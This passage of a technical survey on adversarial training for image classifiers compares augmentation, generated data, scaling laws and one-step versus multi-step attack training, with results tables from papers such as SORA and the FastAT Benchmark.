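| 300 epochs | 48.6 | 44.0 | 49.5 | 48.1 |

From the first row to the last, the recipe adds 11.5 to 13.7 points. Within a row, the two architectures differ by at most 7.3 points with the same type of stem. With a convolutional stem and a pre-trained start, the transformer leads by 2.1 points, but heavy augmentation puts ConvNeXt 3.5 points ahead. Longer training then reduces that lead to 1.4 points, which is small for a test on 5,000 images.

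The recipe's steps also depend on each other. Heavy augmentation added about 5 points to a pre-trained ConvNeXt, but training failed when Singh and colleagues started from random weights with the same augmentation. If they had tested only without pre-training, heavy augmentation would have seemed unusable with ConvNeXt.

Pre-training also complicates the comparison of stems. Pre-trained networks were available only with the patch stem, so Singh and colleagues added a new convolutional stem to these networks and gave them another 100 epochs of standard training. This extra training may account for part of the transformer's 5.2-point gain from the convolutional stem in the second row. In the first row, where all networks start from random weights, the gain is 2.6 points for the transformer and 0.5 for ConvNeXt.

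Comparing scores from different papers confounds the effects of architecture and training recipe even more. Singh and colleagues list a ConvNeXt-T that Debenedetti and colleagues trained for 110 epochs with a one-step attack. It scored 44.40%, while the same architecture scored 48.60% under the longest recipe here. Four versions of ViT-S from different teams range from 36.56% to 44.04%. The best ConvNeXt-T in this list scores 12 points higher than the worst ViT-S, but the gap is 4.6 points when both architectures use the same 300-epoch recipe.

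The stem had a much larger effect on accuracy under attacks that were not used in training. After 300 epochs, the convolutional stem raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy from 38.0% to 48.4% under an attack that limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each colour value. It added only 0.9 points under the attack used in training.

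## Data augmentation, extra data and generated data

An overfitted classifier has learned peculiarities of its training images, and the usual remedy is to train it on more varied images. These can be altered copies of the existing images, newly collected images, or images made by a generative model. In adversarial training, altering images seemed useless at first, while adding new images raised robust accuracy by several times as much as using a better training objective.

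### Cutout, mixup and CutMix

Nearly all CIFAR-10 training uses random cropping, which pads each image by 4 pixels on every side and then cuts out a 32-by-32 window. Stronger augmentations change more of the image. Cutout blanks out a random patch, mixup blends two images, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image onto another.

Rice and colleagues tried cutout and mixup in 2020. Both slowed robust overfitting, but neither clearly beat early stopping with random crops. Two other teams got similar negative results that year, according to *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021). In that paper, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without weight averaging, training a WRN-28-10 with TRADES for 400 epochs. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack's two gradient attacks combined with MultiTargeted.

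| Augmentation | Latest weights (%) | Averaged weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27 | 49.74 |
| Random crops | 53.66 | 54.44 |
| CutMix | about 52.5 | 57.50 |

(The CutMix score without averaging follows from a gain of 3.82 points that they report for a pair of such networks.)

CutMix scores about a point lower than random crops on the latest weights but 3 points higher on averaged weights. Someone who tested the two changes separately would have found that averaging adds 0.8 points and CutMix loses 1.1, and might have dropped both. The interaction between them is about 4 points, larger than either effect alone. The first row also shows that random crops, which papers seldom discuss, add 11 points without averaging.

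Rebuffi and colleagues explain the interaction by comparing weight averaging with an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions one averages. If a network's output is roughly linear in its weights over the range that the average covers, then

$$f\Big(x;\ \sum_k w_k\theta_k\Big) \approx \sum_k w_k\, f(x;\theta_k),$$

so averaging the saved weights $\theta_k$ with shares $w_k$ does nearly the same as averaging their predictions. An ensemble works best when its members are equally good but make different mistakes. CutMix meets both conditions. Robust accuracy stayed flat after the learning rate dropped, and each of three snapshots from one run made, on average, 888 errors in 10,000 images that the other two did not make. With random crops alone, the later snapshots get steadily worse, so a long average takes in more and more damaged ones. The best decay rate for random crops was 0.9925,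 a window of about 133 updates, whereas with CutMix accuracy kept rising as the window grew.

How much an augmentation changes the image also matters. Cutout and CutMix worked best with patches 20 pixels wide, which cover a large part of a 32-pixel image. Mixup worked best when one of the two images made up most of the blend, but still gained only 0.9 points over random crops. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys fine local patterns that a robust network relies on, while pasting leaves them intact within each patch.

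CutMix with averaging raised robust accuracy by 2.9 to 3.6 points on four sizes of Wide ResNet, and also raised clean accuracy. On a ResNet-18, it raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points, probably because the small network could not fit the harder images that CutMix produces. Testing only on ResNet-18 would therefore understate the benefit of CutMix. On SVHN, the gain was only 0.5 points, because each photograph contains several digits and a pasted patch can cover the labelled one.

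### Extra photographs with predicted labels

Adding new images helps much more than augmenting existing ones. Gowal and colleagues (2020) added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10, which raised the accuracy of a WRN-28-10 under their combined attacks from 50.80% to 58.41% with plain PGD training. Changing the training objective instead raised it to at most 52.76%, using a version of TRADES whose attack maximizes the cross-entropy loss.

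The images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, and had no reliable labels. The team used pseudo-labels, which are the predictions of another classifier:

1. Train an ordinary, non-robust classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Remove copies of the CIFAR-10 test images from the large collection.
3. Score the remaining images with the classifier and keep the highest-scoring ones for each class.
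4. Use the predicted class as the label, and train the robust network on attacked versions of these images.

The method works because ordinary classifiers are very accurate on clean images. The one in this study classified 95.86% of the test set correctly, compared with 84.85% for the robust network trained without extra images. The robust network therefore learns from a teacher that is more accurate on clean images, though less resistant to attacks.

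The run with extra photographs also processed more images, about 20 million in 19,500 updates, compared with 10 million in 78,000 updates for the run without them. The additional training does not explain the gain, because 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 alone did no better than 200.

Small differences in how the team picked the photographs changed the result.

| Extra photographs | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under combined attacks (%) |
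|---|---|---|
| 500,000, from an earlier study | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| 200,000, new selection | 90.95 | 57.29 |
| 500,000, new selection | 90.68 | 59.12 |
| 1,000,000, new selection | 91.00 | 58.89 |

Running the same procedure with a different classifier added 0.7 points at the same size. Two papers that both report "500,000 extra images" can therefore differ by as much as the gains reported for many new methods. Gowal and colleagues conclude that going from 500,000 to a million images is harmful, because the lower-scoring photographs belong less clearly to the ten classes. However, the drop is only 0.23 points, and ten runs of the baseline had a standard deviation of 0.25, so the results show a plateau but little evidence of a decline.

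The ratio of CIFAR-10 images to extra images in each batch also affects results. There are ten times as many extra images, so an even split shows each CIFAR-10 image ten times as often as each extra one. A ratio of 3 to 7 reduced this to about four times as often and added 0.95 points. Label smoothing, which might have reduced the effect of wrong pseudo-labels, did not help.

### Making the images with a generator

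The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced the photographs with images from a generative model that had seen only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They trained the generator and an ordinary classifier, drew a million images from the generator, labelled them with the classifier, and trained the robust network on both sets. The training objective becomes

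$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,\hat y)\Big],$$

where $\hat y$ is the pseudo-label and $\alpha$ is the share of original images. An $\alpha$ of 0.3 means three original images for every seven generated ones, as *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) spells out.

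It is not obvious that generated images should help, since the generator learns only from the training set. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that extra images must be varied and fill gaps between the originals to be useful. Mixup images don't meet the second condition. Their nearest neighbour among training images, test images and other mixup images was a training image 90% of the time.

One test of the idea used a deliberately crude generator, a multivariate Gaussian distribution fitted to the 5,000 training images of each class. Its samples are blurs of colour with hardly any recognisable object. Filling 20% of each batch with them raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. The true gain may be smaller, because 20% was the best of several proportions tried and ten baseline runs had a standard deviation of 0.39. More capable generators produced larger gains.

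| Source of a million images | FID | Accuracy under combined attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No generated images | – | 54.44 |
| Gaussian for each class | 117.62 | 55.37 |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51 |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99 |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17 |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73 |

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how far the distribution of generated images is from that of real images, so lower is better. DDPM is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image through many small denoising steps. StyleGAN2 has a slightly better FID than DDPM, but training on its images gave 2.6 points less robustness. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues found that StyleGAN2 images are a little closer to the training set than to the test set, which suggests mild memorisation, while DDPM images are about equally close to both. Training on a million DDPM images and no original images gave better robustness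 than training on the original images alone.

Adversarial training can still work with rather poor pseudo-labels. The WRN-28-10 reached 58.15% when the classifier that labelled the data was 74.47% accurate on the test set, and 60.73% when the classifier was 95.68% accurate.

With 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs, a WRN-70-16 reached 66.10%, slightly above the 65.88% the same architecture had reached with 500,000 photographs. Generated images helped less on ImageNet, whose images are larger, raising a ResNet-152 from 44.44% to 45.30%. ImageNet already has over a million training images, so generated ones add less new information.

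### Better generators and longer training

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept nearly the same procedure but switched the generator to EDM, a newer diffusion model with an FID of about 1.8. EDM generates images for a given class, so they need no pseudo-labels. The team scored 5 million images with an ordinary classifier and kept the top 20% in each class. They skipped this filter for larger sets.

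In their setup, every epoch contains 50,000 images, so using generated data adds no training time per epoch. At a mixing ratio of 0.3, 15,000 of these images are original and 35,000 are generated. They trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with different numbers of generated images and measured AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Generated images | Best checkpoint (%) | Final (%) |
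|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 50,000 | 55.71 | 48.85 |
| 100,000 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 200,000 | 59.91 | 59.11 |
| 500,000 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 5 million | 64.05 | 64.05 |
| 50 million | 64.53 | 64.51 |

Robust overfitting decreases as the set grows and disappears at 500,000 images. Early stopping adds 9 points in the first row but nothing at 500,000 images. Comparing final weights would therefore attribute an 18-point gain to generated data, even though early stopping alone provides half of it.

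The apparent plateau after a million images is partly an artefact of the short runs. In 400 epochs the network draws 14 million generated images, so it is never trained on most of a set of 50 million. With 20 million images and batches of 2,048, accuracy kept improving in longer runs, from 63.84% after 400 epochs to 67.30% after 2,400. Without generated images, going from 400 epochs to 800 lowered the best checkpoint's accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%. Generated data therefore makes longer training worthwhile, and a method trained on it for 400 epochs is at a disadvantage of more than 3 points against one trained for 2,400.

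The best values of other settings also change once data is plentiful. With a million generated images, CutMix scored 62.81%, against 63.35% for random crops and flips. Five runs with crops and flips had a standard deviation of 0.12, so the difference is probably real. None of the five stronger augmentations that Wang and colleagues tried improved results, which makes sense if augmentation had helped by reducing overfitting that no longer occurs.

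The preferred batch size also changed. Pang and colleagues had found 128 best on CIFAR-10 alone, but with 5 million generated images and a fixed initial learning rate, accuracy rose from 63.90% at a batch size of 128 to 65.50% at 2,048. These figures need some caution because the same experiment lists 65.21% at a batch size of 512, while the table above gives 64.05% for what seems to be the same configuration. The mixing ratio may differ, since the team used 0.2 for most sets of more than a million images.

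Better image quality clearly improves robust accuracy up to a point. EDM lets the user choose the number of denoising steps. Five steps gave an FID of 35.5 and 57.78% robust accuracy, ten gave 2.5 and 62.81%, and twenty gave 1.8 and 63.35%. At twenty steps, robust accuracy was about 0.9 points lower with images generated without a class input.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement over the earlier work comes from the generator. Wang and colleagues got 63.96% with a WRN-28-10, a million generated images, batches of 1,024 and 800 epochs, and they list an earlier DDPM-based network with the same four settings at 60.73%. But their recipe also includes label smoothing, which added 0.5 points by itself. Their largest network, a WRN-70-16 trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million images, reached 70.69% under AutoAttack and 93.25% clean accuracy.

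### Do generated images inflate the score?

*FastAT Benchmark* repeats a claim that large synthetic training sets bias estimates of robustness upward. If this means that a method scores higher when trained with generated images, the claim is true and matters for any comparison. In the table above, extra images raise results by up to 10 points at the best checkpoint, far more than the gap between PGD training and TRADES.

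The more serious possibility is that the measured accuracy overstates the network's real robustness, for example because of gradient masking. The results of Wang and colleagues count against this. Without generated images, accuracy at the end of training was 1.2 points higher under forty-step PGD than under AutoAttack. The gap was 1.0 points with a million generated images and 0.7 with 50 million. Masking should have widened the gap, but as with label smoothing, this check cannot rule masking out.

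Leakage is a more plausible danger. A generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set cannot copy the test images. On TinyImageNet, however, Wang and colleagues also used a generator trained on the full ImageNet, of which TinyImageNet is a subset. Robust accuracy was 31.30%, compared with 23.40% for a generator trained on TinyImageNet alone. The ImageNet generator was trained on far more photographs of the same kinds of object, perhaps including some of the test images, so its output is effectively external data. A claim of "no external data" should cover the generator's training set as well as the classifier's.

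### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

If more data, better data and larger networks all help, a team with a fixed budget has to decide how to divide it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted formulas to the results of a large set of training runs. Their main formula predicts the test loss under attack from the number of weights $N$, the number of training images $D$ and the FID of the images. Written compactly, it is

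$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\varepsilon}.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third remains however large the network and dataset become, and only better images can lower it. The constants $A$, $B$, $E$, $a$, $b$, $\zeta$ and $\varepsilon$ are fitted to the runs.

The team first fitted the formula to 40 runs on images from the best generator, covering eight networks with 6 to 316 million weights and five datasets of 5 to 100 million images. They then fitted the two quality exponents on images from three settings of a weaker generator. The fitted formula predicted the loss well on two image sources they had left out. It fitted poorly when they included the worst images, which had an FID of 35.5, so they needed a more complicated formula for those.

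Training cost is proportional to $N \times D$. Minimising the loss at a fixed cost gives

$$N^{*} \propto C^{\,b/(a+b)}, \qquad D^{*} \propto C^{\,a/(a+b)},$$

where $C$ is the computation. The fitted exponents are 0.48 and 0.52, so ten times the computation should go into a network and a dataset that are each about three times as large. By this standard, the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues was too big for its data. A WRN-82-8 with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained with the same computation on more images, reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points more. Some of that may come from better images, since the recommendations assumed a generator with an FID of 1.65.

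With a larger budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-94-16 on 500 million samples. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, the record in 2024. They also mention 300 million unique generated images, so the 500 million samples presumably include repeats. The table lists this result with earlier leading scores.

| Year | Network | Extra training images | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
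|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | None | 57.20 |
| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | 500,000 photographs | 65.88 |
| 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 100 million from DDPM | 66.11 |
| 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million from EDM | 70.69 |
| 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 73.71 |

The networks in the first four rows have the same architecture, and all were trained using TRADES with SiLU activations and weight averaging. Most of the 13.5-point rise from the first row to the fourth therefore comes from data and the longer training that data makes worthwhile.

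The formula also predicts that accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Matching human accuracy would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, whereas the record network took somewhat more than $10^{21}$. The exact limit is uncertain because the prediction involves a very long extrapolation and a conversion from loss to accuracy.

The study gives a second reason to expect a limit. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the record network, and got about 64% of them right. Assuming that people would recognise all the others, average human accuracy on the attacked test set is 90.46%. The team judged 727 images "invalid" because the labelled object was no longer recognisable. For 39% of these, most of the human judges chose the same wrong class as the network. The perturbation limit of 8/255 was supposed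 to leave the true label unchanged, but by this count it fails to do so for about 7% of the test set, at least when the attack targets a very robust network.

The human figure is only a rough estimate, because three judges from the research team are a small and unusual sample. They also made mistakes on the same images before the attack. The reported drop of 25% implies that their accuracy then was 85 to 89%, so some of the human error comes from blurry 32-pixel photographs. Excluding the invalid images raises the record network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The gap is still about 17 points, so invalid images explain the ceiling better than they explain why networks are still far below it.

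### How much data, and which images

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, give a theoretical reason why robustness can need so much more data than ordinary accuracy. Imagine inputs with $d$ coordinates. The first $d-1$ are each +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of them. The last coordinate is a tiny number whose sign equals the label. An ordinary classifier just reads the last coordinate and is always right. An attacker can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule, and since the rule is arbitrary, it can only memorise the combinations it has seen. With $n$ training examples its expected robust accuracy is at most

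$$\frac12 + \frac{n}{2^{d}},$$

which stays near chance until $n$ approaches the number of combinations. A perfectly robust classifier exists all along, but nobody could learn it from a dataset of ordinary size.

CIFAR-10 has a milder form of the same structure. When Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, only about 2% of the variance remained, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy on what was left. A robust network cannot use such faint signals, because a small perturbation can erase them.

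They also trained networks on fractions of CIFAR-10, adding epochs to keep the computation constant. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of robust accuracy, while adding computation alone helped much less. These points are not comparable with AutoAttack scores, because the networks limit how fast their output can change, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on robustness, and because perturbations are limited by their Euclidean length.

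*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 existing vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times more data was associated with an attack success rate 3.2 points lower, and a model ten times larger with a rate 13.4 points lower. Larger models also tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59), so these simple trends do not separate the two effects. The attacks included visible masks, corruptions and style changes, with no access to the network and no limit on the perturbation. The results have little bearing on PGD training, but like the CIFAR-10 results, they suggest that data quality matters. DINOv2, trained on a curated collection, slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many images.

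Choosing images well might also save work within a fixed dataset. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack only a quarter of each batch and train on the rest unaltered. They favour images near the decision boundary by giving each a selection weight of

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{\lvert z_y - \max_{j\neq y} z_j\rvert + c},$$

where $z$ are the class scores and $c$ is a small constant. An image on which the correct class leads by 0.1 is about twenty times as likely to be attacked as one on which it leads by 2.

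On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, this selection gave 40.25% accuracy under forty-step PGD, compared with 38.02% for attacking every image and 30.23% for attacking a random quarter. A second selection rule, based on the direction of each image's gradient, gave 32.19%. The baseline is weak, since Pang and colleagues had measured 53.58% under ten-step PGD with the same architecture. Ye and colleagues report a 22% cut in time, from 256 to 199 minutes, although they describe the time as nearly halved.

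They say they tested with AutoAttack but give no AutoAttack scores. Those scores matter more than usual for this method because it trains on clean and attacked images together, and a ResNet-18 normally shares its batch-normalisation layers between them. In the experiment by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, that combination looked robust under PGD but failed under AutoAttack.

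## The number of attack steps in training and what it costs

Attacking only some of the images reduces the computation needed for adversarial training, but it is more common to attack every image with fewer steps. Many methods use a single step, and their inventors often claim that this loses little or no robustness.

### Counting passes

Each attack step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, like an ordinary training update, but uses the gradient with respect to the image instead of the weights. Training with $K$ attack steps therefore takes $K+1$ forward-backward passes per update, so ten-step PGD takes eleven and a one-step attack takes two. TRADES needs another forward pass for the clean images.

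Eleven passes cost somewhat less than eleven times ordinary training. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, because it computes gradients for both the weights and the signals between layers. An attack step needs only the gradients for the signals. If the code skips the rest, the cost relative to ordinary training is about

$$\frac{2K+3}{3},$$

which is 7.7 for ten steps and 1.7 for one. Measured times differ even less. In the FastAT Benchmark, PGD training took 3.5 times as long as plain one-step training on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao do not state how many steps their PGD training used. With ten steps, the times would imply about 15 minutes of fixed work per run, such as loading images and testing checkpoints.

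Ten attack steps became a common choice because using more didn't seem to help, while using fewer seemed risky. Gowal and colleagues found no significant improvement from more than ten steps. They cite earlier work by Qin and colleagues in which training with fewer than seven often led to gradient masking unless the experimenters took special care.

*SORA* suggests that even two steps can be safe. It compares training with two steps of 4 levels and ten steps of 2 levels on four CIFAR-10 architectures. Two-step training showed no sign of gradient masking, as accuracy was only 4.3 to 4.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under ten-step PGD, compared with 4.5 to 4.9 points for ten-step training. The two-step networks were about 4 points less robust under AutoAttack, but their clean accuracy was 4 to 5 points higher. Using fewer steps therefore had much the same effect as lowering beta in TRADES.

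### One-step and free training

In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter revived one-step training by adding a random start. Their attack first changes each colour value by a random amount within the limit of 8 levels. It then takes one step of 10 levels in the direction of the gradient's sign and clips the total change to the limit. If the gradient is positive, a value that starts 5 levels up would reach 15, so clipping sets it to 8, while a value that starts 6 levels down ends only 4 levels up.

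N-FGSM, a 2022 variant, starts with random noise of up to 16 levels, twice the limit, then takes a step of 8 levels and does not clip the result. Some training perturbations therefore reach 24 levels, three times the test-time limit.

Free training, which Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues introduced in 2019, gets the attack from gradients that training computes anyway:

1. The program adds the current perturbation to a batch and runs one forward and backward pass.
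2. It uses the gradient with respect to the weights to update the network, and the gradient with respect to the images to update the perturbation.
3. It repeats this $m$ times on the same batch, then carries the perturbation over to the next one.

Each batch takes $m$ passes, so free training uses fewer epochs to limit the total computation. *SORA* uses eight replays and 10 epochs, which takes 80 passes over the dataset. Thirty epochs would take 60 passes with a one-step attack and 330 with ten-step PGD.

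The table gives results from *SORA* on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18 that normalises signals before each convolution.

| Training attack | Passes per batch | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under ten-step PGD (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no random start | 2 | 83.80 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| One step, random start | 2 | 82.61 | 47.16 | 42.48 |
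| N-FGSM | 2 | 79.05 | 48.73 | 43.95 |
| Free, eight replays | 8 | 77.53 | 46.52 | 42.23 |
| Two-step PGD | 3 | 83.78 | 46.86 | 42.30 |
| Ten-step PGD | 11 | 79.37 | 50.60 | 46.15 |

Training with one-step N-FGSM gives more robust models than training with two-step PGD, so the size of the training perturbation matters as well as the number of steps. *SORA* proposes another one-step method. Raising its maximum training perturbation from 12 levels to 20 increased accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.7% to 49.4% but reduced clean accuracy from 84.0% to 75.9%.

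Weight decay also affects the gap between PGD training and one-step or free training. In experiments by Pang and colleagues, raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 helped PGD training more than it helped the other two methods, so a comparison at 0.0002 could make the gap look about 2 points smaller than a comparison at 0.0005.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting caused the zero in the first row of the table. The collapse usually takes less than an epoch, and the one-step attack used in training does not reveal it. A collapsed ResNet-18 in *SORA* had 85.2% accuracy on clean images, 86.0% under the one-step attack and 0.06% under ten-step PGD.

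An attack can raise accuracy because the attacker computes the perturbation from the true label, and the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. This works only for perturbations like those in training. Another collapsed network had 38% accuracy under a one-step attack of 3 levels and 91% under one of 5 levels, so the loss must rise and then fall again along the attack's path.

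Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed an explanation in 2020. A one-step attack computes the gradient once and assumes that it still points uphill at the end of the step. They measured how well this assumption holds by comparing the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random nearby point:

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is uniform noise within the perturbation limit. The value is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. When it is low, a full-size step can overshoot the region of high loss. The network then trains on examples that are too easy, which leaves the harder ones in between undefended.

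The timing of the collapse fits this account. In a one-step run reported in *SORA*, gradient alignment began to fall around batch 3,775, and accuracies under one-step and ten-step attacks visibly separated around batch 3,825, about an eighth of an epoch later. This does not prove that misalignment causes the collapse, because both could result from the same change in the weights.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also added a penalty on misalignment to the training loss. The penalty prevents the collapse in many CIFAR-10 experiments but slows training, because the program has to differentiate through a gradient. In the FastAT Benchmark, training with this penalty took 94 minutes, compared with 32 for random-start training without it.

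They attributed the benefit of random starts to smaller perturbations, and with the settings above, the average change is about 6.9 levels instead of 8. But this can't be the whole explanation, because N-FGSM also avoids collapse on CIFAR-10 with an average change of 10 levels. *SORA* argues that varying the perturbation size matters more, because it keeps the network from specialising in one size.

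### Twenty-one rows of the FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao used a one-cycle learning-rate schedule and kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images (1,000 for each CIFAR dataset). They set the decay for weight averaging to 0.9995 and label smoothing to 0.4. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three seeds, and training time on CIFAR-10. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images.

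| Method | Main idea | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | TinyImageNet (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, weight averaging | Several attack steps | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 | 117 |
| NuAT | Penalty on changed predictions | 50.10 | 14.41 | 10.20 | 49 |
| LIET | Less label information | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 | 43 |
| FGSM-PGI | Start from past perturbations | 49.89 | 26.29 | 19.55 | 44 |
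| FGSM-FUAP | Start from a shared perturbation | 49.73 | 25.95 | 19.10 | 49 |
| FGSM-CUAP | Start from a shared perturbation | 49.55 | 25.85 | 19.19 | 45 |
| FGSM-UAP | Start from a shared perturbation | 49.44 | 25.84 | 18.90 | 43 |
| GAT | Guided attack | 49.15 | 22.06 | 11.33 | 48 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | Smoother convergence | 48.64 | 26.20 | 18.74 | 30 |
| FGSM-PCO | Two-level optimisation | 48.52 | 19.97 | 11.24 | 50 |
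| GradAlign | Gradient-alignment penalty | 47.99 | 25.37 | 17.87 | 94 |
| N-FGSM | More noise, no clipping to the limit | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 | 32 |
| N-AAER | Penalty on attacks that lower the loss | 47.38 | 22.74 | – | 31 |
| ZeroGrad | Ignores small gradients | 45.94 | 25.00 | 18.15 | 32 |
| FGSM-MEP-CS | Smoother convergence | 45.35 | 24.86 | 18.23 | 36 |
| Free training | Batch replay | 44.34 | 21.76 | 13.51 | 33 |
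| PGD training | Several attack steps | 44.33 | 21.44 | 17.04 | 116 |
| FGSM-RS | Random start | 43.09 | 21.42 | 16.33 | 32 |
| SSAT | Adjusts the step size | 38.33 | 18.83 | 11.94 | 35 |
| FGSM-AT | Plain one-step attack | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 | 33 |
| ELLE | Penalty on curved loss | 32.46 | 21.21 | 18.81 | 49 |

The plain one-step attack scores 37.28% here, whereas the equivalent network in *SORA* scored zero. Checkpoint selection probably explains the difference, since it can keep weights from before a collapse. The network's clean accuracy was only 69.2%, which suggests the best checkpoint came early. ELLE's average on CIFAR-10 is low probably because one of its three runs collapsed.

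Pan and Yao say the ranking of methods is broadly the same across datasets, but there are large exceptions. NuAT is the best one-step method on CIFAR-10 but the worst method in the table on the other two datasets. GAT and FGSM-PCO beat plain PGD training by 4 to 5 points on CIFAR-10 but trail it by almost 6 points on TinyImageNet.

NuAT's failure may be due to the weight of its penalty. *SORA* reduced this weight from 4 to 1 on datasets with many classes because training otherwise collapsed. With the lower weight, NuAT reached 22.13% on CIFAR-100 with a PreActResNet-18 and was the most robust one-step method there. If Pan and Yao kept the CIFAR-10 value, their CIFAR-100 result reflects the penalty's weight more than the method itself.

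Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET and the three methods that start from a shared perturbation, so their common settings may suit these methods particularly well. However, FGSM-PGI, which another team developed, does about as well on all three datasets.

### Which PGD baseline?

On CIFAR-10, the claim that one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training holds only against PGD training without averaging. Compared with PGD training with averaging, LIET comes within 0.3 points on CIFAR-100 and leads by 0.1 points on TinyImageNet, in less than half the time. These results support "match" on those two datasets, but the lead is too small to support "surpass".

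The ranking of training methods also depends on the attack used for testing. Under ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10, six one-step methods beat PGD training with averaging, and LIET leads it by 1.6 points. Under AutoAttack, LIET is 0.5 points behind. Testing only with PGD would therefore have made one-step training look better than PGD training.

The plain PGD row probably did not use weight averaging, although every method was supposed to, since there is a separate row for PGD with averaging. Memory use also suggests this. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD used 1.30 GB, while every other method used at least 1.39 GB. The difference between the two PGD rows was 0.09 GB on both CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, even though total memory was more than three times as high on TinyImageNet. This suggests that the extra memory held copies of the weights, because memory for activations would have grown with the images.

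Averaging alone is unlikely to explain all of the 6.2-point difference between the two rows. It added 1.4 points for Gowal and colleagues, and 1.1 points on a ResNet-18 for Wu, Wang and Chen. The plain row's 44.33% is also about 4 points below the 48.51% that Pang and colleagues got from PGD training of a ResNet-18 without averaging. The plain network may have been trained without label smoothing or checkpoint selection as well. Its higher clean accuracy, 85.4% compared with 82.4%, is consistent with overfitting. In any case, 44.33% is a poor estimate of what PGD training can achieve on this architecture.

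### Default settings on new datasets

Most one-step methods take their default settings from experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *SORA* tested them on two datasets of small medical images: PathMNIST, which shows nine kinds of tissue from colorectal cancer slides, and TissueMNIST, which shows eight kinds of kidney cell. The perturbation limit was 8/255 for PathMNIST and 3/255 for the greyscale TissueMNIST images. All the networks were PreActResNet-18s.

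| Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-10 | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 42.48 | 1.03 | 0.12 |
| GradAlign | 42.49 | 0.77 | 15.51 |
| N-FGSM | 43.95 | 1.90 | 48.15 |
| ELLE | 40.63 | 34.60 | 42.67 |
| *SORA*'s method | 43.83 | 35.54 | 47.06 |
| Two-step PGD | 42.30 | 40.84 | 46.75 |
| Ten-step PGD | 46.15 | 50.70 | 48.56 |

One-step training with a random start is within 4 points of ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 but almost 50 points behind it on PathMNIST. A second attack step is worth the extra compute on PathMNIST, because two-step PGD beats every one-step method there and takes only three passes instead of two.

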